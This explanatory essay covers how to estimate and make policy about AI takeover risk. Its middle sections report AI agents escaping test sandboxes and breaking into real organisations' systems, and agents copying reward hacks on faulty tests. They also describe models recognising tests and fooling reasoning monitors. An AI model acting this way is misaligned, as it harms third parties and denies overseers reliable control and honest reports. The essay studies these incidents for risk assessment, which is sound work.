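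Answers of 5% are suspiciously common for AI, and some probably come from this habit. It can't be the whole explanation, because the concerned participants had detailed reasons for figures well above 5% and the sceptics were willing to go below 0.1%. Modesty is also a poor reason to raise or lower an estimate of AI risk. We can dismiss the banana peel because we know how people die, and the asteroid plot because we know something about murderers and orbits. A forecaster who gives AI takeover one chance in a million needs similar knowledge about machines that don't exist yet. Without it, an estimate lowered to avoid humility bias is as unsupported as the original.

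Modest forecasters could at least check their own calibration, which takes only a few hundred ordinary questions. If far fewer than one in twenty of the things they call 5% likely come true, they should lower such estimates.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Forecasts about 2100, or about events that nobody would survive, can't be checked against outcomes in time to reward the forecasters. *Reciprocal scoring* is meant to solve this problem by rewarding forecasters for how well they predict one another's forecasts. The reasoning is that if everyone else is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

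There is some evidence that it works. Researchers tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But the Covid-19 forecasters had case counts and earlier outbreaks to study, so effort would tend to lead them to similar answers.

The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI takeover. Eighty hours of effort left the median sceptic's estimate almost unchanged, and forecasters can now guess others' answers from the tournament's published results. A superforecaster who privately believes the risk of extinction is 5%, but expects colleagues to stay near the published median of 0.38%, will earn more by answering 0.4% than by answering honestly. If many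 forecasters reason this way, their answers will cluster around the published median, and the narrower ranges in later tournaments will seem to show that they are converging on the truth.

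## What can smaller incidents and laboratory tests show?

Forecasters can get evidence about their estimates before 2100. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times, and researchers can watch agents misbehave in repeated experiments. But it is hard to tell what an incident that people contained implies about one that they might not contain.

### Scaling up from small events

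The most direct method is to count small events, measure how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger, and extend the trend to the size that matters. This works well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy rises. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists can therefore estimate how often much larger objects hit the Earth, and how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The extrapolation is believable because big and small asteroids obey the same laws of motion. But titotal points out that the data can't show whether people would manage to deflect a big one.

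titotal tries the same thing with terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The number of deaths follows a *power law*, which means that each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, the frequency of attacks falls by the same factor. On a graph where both axes rise in powers of ten, a power law is a straight line. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years.

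titotal recommends not taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation extends it by another seven. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times lower. The data could easily hide such a curve. Suppose the drop below the straight line, measured in powers of ten, grows with the square of the distance along it. A curve that cut the final answer a thousandfold would then cut the number of attacks at the top of the observed range by slightly less than half, and attacks that large are so rare that statisticians might not notice. The steepness of the line also changed over the fifty years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

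AI incidents are an even worse basis for extrapolation. They have caused too few deaths to establish a trend, which is partly why none of the curves Freitas-Groff fitted to them passed a statistical test. titotal adds that a good fit would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current AI, while people are worried about future systems. Deaths are also a poor measure of how close an incident came to a takeover, because AI systems could take control without killing anyone.

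The number of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its AI model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500. The search had missed some transcripts, and a seventh run turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, making the rate about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although Claude's behaviour was the same. A more useful figure would be how often a model attacks a real target when it has the chance and can't complete its task otherwise, but nobody knows how many of the transcripts meet those conditions.

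*Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. A graph of known incidents by month would therefore rise steeply in the summer of 2026, partly because the companies started looking then.

### How regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators estimate how likely each small event was to become a full accident. They call a partial failure that shares steps with the disaster a *precursor*. Analysts take the reactor's event trees and fault trees, mark everything that failed during the event as failed, keep the usual failure rates for everything else, and recalculate the chance that the core melts. After a fire like the one at Browns Ferry, for example, they would assume that the burnt cooling systems were gone and estimate how often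 the remaining ways of cooling the core would also fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the recalculated chance is at least one in a million.

This method lets analysts estimate risk from a record that contains no accidents. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without a core melt. Using the rule of three, analysts can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1 in 333 per reactor-year. But suppose the reactors also had five near misses, with chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1% of ending in a core melt. These chances add up to 0.02 expected core melts in 1,000 reactor-years, an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year.

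The method also guards against the mistake NASA's managers made with the Shuttle's eroded O-rings, because a precursor analyst would have asked how often hot gas would burn all the way through one.

### The agents that got out

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. The company was measuring how well they could hack, so it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the supposedly isolated environment and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

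According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

Anthropic searched its own records because of this disclosure. It reported three incidents in July and a fourth in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In these cases, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test incorrectly and left the connection open. Claude therefore didn't have to break out, and it attacked real organisations while trying to complete its exercise.

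| Safeguard | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Filters used on public products | Off for the test | Off for the tests |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents broke through | Missing by mistake |
| Company staff | Saw an alert in June and let the test continue | Noticed nothing for up to seven months |
| The organisation under attack | Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents | Neither of the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed |
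| The model's own restraint | Agents went to "extreme lengths" | One model stopped after realising its target was real |
| Limited aims | Agents were after test answers | Claude was after the solution to its exercise |

A precursor analyst would estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. For OpenAI's incident to become a takeover, the agents would have had to pursue lasting control instead of test answers, keep running after people noticed them, gain enough resources to support themselves, and overcome everyone who opposed them. An analyst who gives each of these steps a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of a takeover at 1 in 10,000, while one who gives each a 50% chance would put it at 1 in 16.

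Nuclear analysts could narrow this range by looking up how often pumps fail to start. Nobody has similar records of how often people fail to shut down an AI system that is trying to keep running. Precursor analysis of AI therefore still requires judgement, although it identifies which judgements matter.

Researchers can replay AI incidents, which they can't do with reactor accidents. Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the transcripts to find out what else might have happened. In July the company had been encouraged that its most recent model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but in most of the replays the same model kept attacking. A precursor analyst would therefore count the model's restraint as a safeguard that usually fails.

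Anthropic also varied the evidence shown to another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The distinction matters for estimating the risk because a company can fix a faulty test environment much more easily than a reckless model.

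METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. The investigators used an OpenAI model to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts and, according to Platformer, could not rule out that the model had deceived them. Nuclear analysts don't face this risk with their instruments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to conduct a full investigation of the causes.

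One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives Cotra's personal view, describes the incident as a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The percentage describes how far the incident went towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover was, since the remaining steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

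Cotra's comparison is more worrying as a claim about speed. Precursor analysis works best when the reactor hardly changes from year to year, because each near miss is then evidence about the same machine. If agents can get that much closer to a takeover in six months, a low risk from the July incident is little reassurance about the next one.

### Cheating that spreads

Laboratory experiments can isolate one part of the problem and repeat it thousands of times. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents copy each other's *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any problem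 they couldn't solve honestly.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI | 34% |
| No cheating neighbours in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in such a network | 44% |

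Most of these agents used the same OpenAI model. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, but about a third of the agents who then saw the cheats cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may work as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Both effects probably contribute. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

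The study bears on how misbehavior could spread from one agent to many. Suppose a company has three agents check one another's work, and each would break a certain rule 7% of the time when working alone. If they act independently, all three break it only 0.03% of the time. If one agent's cheating leads each of the others to follow 94% of the time, all three break it at least 6% of the time, about 180 times as often. Barrett and Baum suggested using AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, but this would provide much less protection if the systems copied each other's violations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe alone.

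Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents who copied it from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating starts on its own. But it did start on its own in a Google DeepMind run that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*, in which 100 agents worked together on 71 problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

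None of this shows that AI systems would seek power or could keep it. Cheating on a programming test is a small violation, and the agents had no honest way to pass. Cheating also didn't always carry over to the next problem. In one experiment, 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A forecaster could use these results to reject the assumption that agents misbehave independently, but not to choose a probability for any of Carlsmith's six steps.

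### When a model recognises a test

Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. A model that passes is less likely to be dangerous, but how much less depends on how likely a dangerous model is to fail. Suppose that a safe model always passes, a dangerous one passes 10% of the time, and the developer initially puts the probability of danger at 50%. After a pass, that probability falls to about 9%.

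Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes 82% of the time (80% + 20% × 10%), and a pass lowers the probability of danger only to 45%. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the model recognises it every time. A failure still shows that the model is dangerous, because in this example only a dangerous model can fail.

In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation, which seems to have made its behaviour worse. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it expects no real harm. Developers therefore can't assume that a model would behave better or worse outside the test.

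Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate may mean that Anthropic's training has improved, but the company is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

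Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to reveal misbehaviour this serious. None had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

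### How far should one incident move an estimate?

At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Suppose both agree that an incident like OpenAI's is five times as likely if such a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Both should then multiply their odds by 5.

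| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the incident | 0.12% | 20% |
| Odds before | 1 to 832 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after | 1 to 166 | 5 to 4 |
| Probability after | 0.6% | 56% |

The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 55, although they agree about the evidence and both reason correctly. The sceptic's estimate has risen fivefold but is still below 1%. Many sceptics say they want to see real demonstrations of danger, but one demonstration of this strength would leave them much less worried than the concerned participants were at the start.

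OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's four overlap as evidence, because all five happened during hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, and the same outside company had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Once we know that agents attacked real systems in one such test, it is less surprising that they did so in others, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The later incidents should therefore have likelihood ratios much closer to 1. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each of the five incidents would overstate the evidence, raising the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 79%.

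A likelihood ratio of 5 also limits how strongly a forecaster can have expected the incident. Even if the incident was certain in a world heading for catastrophe, it had at most a 20% chance in any other world. The concerned participant must therefore have given it a probability of at most 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%. Someone who was nearly sure such an incident would happen by 2026 can't now use it to move from 20% to 56%, because the 20% already included most of that expectation.

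### Alarm or warning

The same incident can also move two people's estimates in opposite directions. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which a new model finds many unknown security flaws. One observer concludes that AI is becoming harder to control and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI in time, and lowers theirs.

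Suppose Mina and Tom both think there is a 40% chance that advanced AI systems will try to take control and a 25% chance that people would fail to stop them, which puts the risk of takeover at 10%. After an incident, both raise the 40% to 60%. Mina thinks people's defences are no better than before, so her estimate of the risk rises to 15%. Tom expects the incident to prompt new safeguards that halve the chance of failure, so his estimate falls to 7.5%. The likelihood ratio of the incident is about 1.6 for Mina and 0.7 for Tom, even though they agree on what it revealed about AI.

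Tom's position is reasonable, but if an incident would lower his estimate, years without one must raise it. Otherwise, he could lower his estimate now without waiting to see what happens.

According to the essay, disagreements like this could last indefinitely, because each new event may push the rival camps in opposite directions. That seems too pessimistic here, since Mina and Tom can check within months whether the safeguards appear and whether they work. Some appeared in 2026. OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and later added monitoring and stricter rules for outside partners.

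Mina could reply that the June alert didn't stop OpenAI's test, and that researchers quoted by Axios think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. By late September, according to Parekh, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Tom could take this as evidence that the company is willing to stop when something goes wrong, but Mina could point out that it had to stop again so soon.

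## How can decisions be made without an agreed probability?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while people like Mina and Tom still disagree about the risk. Waiting for better estimates is also a decision, since companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime. Some critics think governments should ignore the existing estimates. Others have developed ways to choose a policy without an agreed probability, though all of them still require some judgement about likelihood.

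### Should governments use the numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to justify its use of power to the people it burdens. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans open models, which anyone can download and run. Companies and users who would have benefited from them can fairly ask why, and "the experts' median was 3%" is a poor answer if nobody can explain where the 3% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately.

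They also point out that the forecasts vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

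Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can conclude that even the smallest chance of extinction outweighs everything else, much as Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Gowers calculates that, even counting only people alive today, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Because an estimate of even 1% could seem to justify stopping AI development, Narayanan and Kapoor want much better evidence for it than anyone has.

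The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* favors policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Its examples include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. It also recommends cautiously promoting competition and open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation depends on a probability, because anyone who makes it must think that superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the added danger.

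Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets a higher standard of justification for measures that respond to harms nobody has yet seen, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Its example is encryption software, which the American government once tried to restrict and which later made online banking possible. But the essay is mostly about criminals and terrorists misusing AI. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI, but would do little to stop a company from losing control of its own system.

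A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. Explicit probabilities can also be compared with events. In mid-December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that numbers help in forecasting wars, but nobody can check forecasts of AI takeover in the same way, and skill at estimating very small probabilities is hard to measure.

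The reply also shows, by accident, how stating numbers makes mistakes easier to spot. In its example, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. The last two figures imply a risk of at least 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. If this person had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry them, nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

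One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should work tolerably well whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a sensible default, but companies that build dangerous AI would also be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, so the companies may also need to justify their actions.

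The economist Tim Harford makes a more practical criticism in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He asks what such forecasts are for, since people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention. He retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't thought about whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which mattered far more to their company. Similarly, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% which kind of failure to prepare for. This is a fair criticism of a bare number, but much less so of an estimate like Carlsmith's, which shows what would have to go wrong, or of a forecast of how much a particular policy would help.

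### Break-even analysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) notes that regulators often know only that a rule's costs and benefits lie within a wide range, and can't say how likely each value is. For such cases Sunstein recommends *break-even analysis*, in which regulators work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. If the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, they can instead work out how probable the catastrophe would have to be.

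Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the measure and f the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − f)pL, and people also pay C. The measure is worthwhile if the saving, fpL, is greater than C, which means that

p > C/(fL).

People can use this formula without agreeing on p, as long as they agree on whether p is above or below the threshold. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical measures, assuming a loss of $500 trillion. The sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the concerned person puts it at 20%, which are the final medians from the adversarial collaboration.

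| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI companies | $1 billion | 1% | 0.02% | yes | yes |
| Large research programme | $100 billion | 5% | 0.4% | no | yes |
| Long worldwide halt to AI development | $75 trillion | 50% | 30% | no | no |

These two people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 160, but they should agree to pay for the audits and reject the halt. Their disagreement matters only for the research programme, whose threshold lies between their estimates.

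*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger that somebody will use it to make a deadly disease. Science would stop being worthwhile if such diseases killed about 0.16% of humanity a year on average, equivalent to losing half of humanity once every 320 years. Figures derived from the 2022 tournament were 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts. The experts' figure was 18 times as high, but both were well below the threshold, so both groups should favour more science. They would still disagree about how valuable it is, since the most pessimistic forecast reduces the returns by 28%.

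*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a much less stable calculation, which the judge Richard Posner made about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, a net gain of $400 million. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year, for ten years, that it would destroy the world, and valued that loss at $500 trillion. This added an expected loss of $500 million, which turned the gain into a net loss of $100 million. But the break-even probability was 1 in 12.5 million a year, so a slightly lower guess would have reversed the conclusion. At the physicists' limit of 2 in a billion a year, the expected loss is only $10 million and the collider is clearly worthwhile.

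Posner's value for the loss matters just as much. He valued each life at about $50,000, while American agencies use about $10 million when they write safety rules. Their figure makes the loss 200 times as large, and even a risk of 2 in a billion a year then has an expected cost of $2 billion, far more than the collider's net benefits. If we value everyone alive today at $10 million each, the break-even probabilities in the table fall by a factor of about 160. The sceptic should then support the research programme, and the remaining disagreement is about the halt, whose break-even probability becomes about 0.18%. People who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about the policy, especially for a takeover that kills few people, because L then depends on how bad it would be to live under AI control.

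The economist Charles Jones uses similar reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of $10 million for an American life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He then assumes that there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. If spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. This calculation gives no value to future generations.

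In Jones's model, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar would save lives worth less than a dollar. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Drawing the risk from 0% to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. The simulations show how the answer varies, but the averages depend on treating every risk in the chosen range as equally likely, which is itself a prior.

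The fraction of risk removed, f, may be even harder to estimate than p. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But they compare a risky future with one in which the spending has made a good outcome certain, and nobody knows how to do that. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. We can estimate the risk from asteroids as if people did nothing to deflect them, but companies already work on controlling their AI systems because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear which existing precautions to leave out when estimating p.

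People's attitudes to risk also affect the threshold, and better forecasts would not settle disagreements about those attitudes. Jones (2025) asked in a set of slides what one-time chance of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 33% if people value each doubling of their income equally. It drops to 2% or less if the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, because more consumption is then worth little compared with staying alive. If AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

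### Using a range instead of one number

A government that can't choose between risk estimates of 0.12% and 20% could use a decision rule that requires only the range. Different rules give different answers on whether to fund the research programme in the table, which costs $100 billion and is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.4%.

A government that is cautious about spending would fund the programme only if it were worthwhile at every probability in the range. It isn't worthwhile at 0.12%, so the government would reject it. This rule protects people from paying for exaggerated fears, but it also lets a single very low estimate block almost any precaution.

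Someone more worried about disaster would assume the highest probability in the range. At 20%, the programme prevents an expected loss of $5 trillion, so the government would fund it. But with this approach, a single very high estimate can justify almost any precaution, and the government may spend so much on AI that it neglects pandemics or nuclear war.

A compromise is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most you could lose by choosing it instead of the alternative. If the true probability is 0.12%, the $100 billion programme prevents an expected loss of only $30 billion, so funding it wastes $70 billion. If the probability is 20%, rejecting the programme leads to an expected loss of $4.9 trillion, net of the money saved. The government would therefore fund it. With only two options and costs like these, this rule always gives the same answer as using the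 midpoint of the range, about 10%. The government is therefore acting as if it had chosen a probability, and that probability depends almost entirely on the highest estimate it included in the range.

### Planning for many futures

*Robust decision making* starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts describe many different futures, test each option in all of them, and look for options that do acceptably in most futures and fail disastrously in only a few. They then try to improve each option for the futures in which it fails. American military planners and Dutch flood engineers use related methods.

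In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI crises. They considered loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each group they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for example in whether somebody intended the harm. One possible scenario is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, planners can work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

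The team then rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on its list for how much they would help in each scenario and what harm they might do. Getting institutions to act quickly and working with other countries did well under most decision rules, but badly when the team counted only abilities that could change the course of a crisis. Shutting down or restricting the AI systems in use came first under that rule, although it was decisive in only 32% of scenarios. At most two people rated each ability, so these results mainly illustrate the method.

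Robust planning is easiest to defend when the best options cost little, such as deciding in advance which agency would lead. But some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 abilities at once, and none could substitute for another. A government that paid for only the six cheapest might still be unable to stop a takeover, and would then have to decide whether one is likely enough to justify paying for the rest.

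Choosing scenarios also involves a judgement about likelihood. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used involved terrorism, which made abilities that help against terrorists look especially valuable. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, and acknowledge that the mix of scenarios therefore implicitly weights each type of threat. If half the scenarios were about rogue AI, a planner would in effect be treating it as half of the problem.

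### Reasonable worst cases

The British government's National Risk Register describes dangers such as pandemics and power failures so that public services can prepare for them. For each one, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version they consider plausible. A hospital can then prepare for the number of patients in that scenario without waiting for experts to agree on how likely a pandemic is.

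However, officials still have to judge likelihood to decide which versions are plausible. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and events with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is high enough for the register. But their estimate of 0.0001% by 2030 averages about 1 in 8 million a year, well below the cut-off. A danger that people expect to grow can therefore stay off the register until there is little time to prepare. The register currently treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

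A proposal published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, would replace a numerical cut-off with a test of evidence. Agencies would have to analyse very unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and wasn't pure conjecture. A danger with no past cases could pass this test, but people who disagree about AI takeover also disagree about whether the arguments that it could happen are conjecture.

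Worst-case planning can also fail by preparing for the wrong disaster. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. An AI takeover could take many more forms than a pandemic, so a detailed plan for one form might not help with the others.

### Agreeing on a trigger

People who disagree about how likely an event is can still agree now on what to do if it happens. AI companies call this an *if-then commitment*. A company might promise, for example, that if tests show its model can help someone make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has stronger safeguards. Nobody has to predict when, or whether, the model will be able to do this.

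The adversarial collaboration's best crux was whether evaluators would find that leading models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. It shows why agreeing in advance to restrict AI after such a finding could appeal to both sides. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if it happened. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of a $500 trillion loss. It is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above 0.4%, so the sceptic should reject it today but accept it after the finding. Promising this now has an expected cost to the sceptic of only $10 billion, because they see a 1% chance of having to pay $1 trillion. The concerned person sees a 25% chance of having to pay and would happily do so.

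Both sides still have to judge how dangerous AI would be at the trigger point and whether the tests would detect in time that a model had reached it. They may not if the model recognises that it is being tested. A lower trigger point would give more warning but would restrict more harmless models.

Companies may also break their commitments. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' thresholds differ widely and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a company has crossed one. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. That condition is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to verify and enforce the commitments, and to prepare their own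 responses before any company reaches a threshold.

### Missed disasters and false alarms

Any trigger can be set too high or too low. The same trade-off was part of a dispute between Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events. In 2022 Taleb and colleagues called research on superforecasting a "masquerade". They were worried about *fat-tailed* risks, where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Being slightly better at predicting ordinary events is little use if you miss a ruinous one. They recommended strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, without waiting for good probability estimates.

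In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the research was never meant to estimate such risks. Its organisers had chosen questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and nobody had tested whether the same training helps with much rarer events. But the paper argued that Taleb needs probabilities too, because he accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and people can't separate those from serious ones without judging which are more likely to be true. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

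Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with curves based roughly on the accuracy of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

| Share of real dangers caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last two columns show the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. More accurate forecasters catch the same number of disasters with fewer false alarms, but even superforecasters have to raise the alarm about nearly everything to catch 99% of them. The curves probably overstate how well forecasters would do on AI takeover, because they are based on performance on much more ordinary questions.

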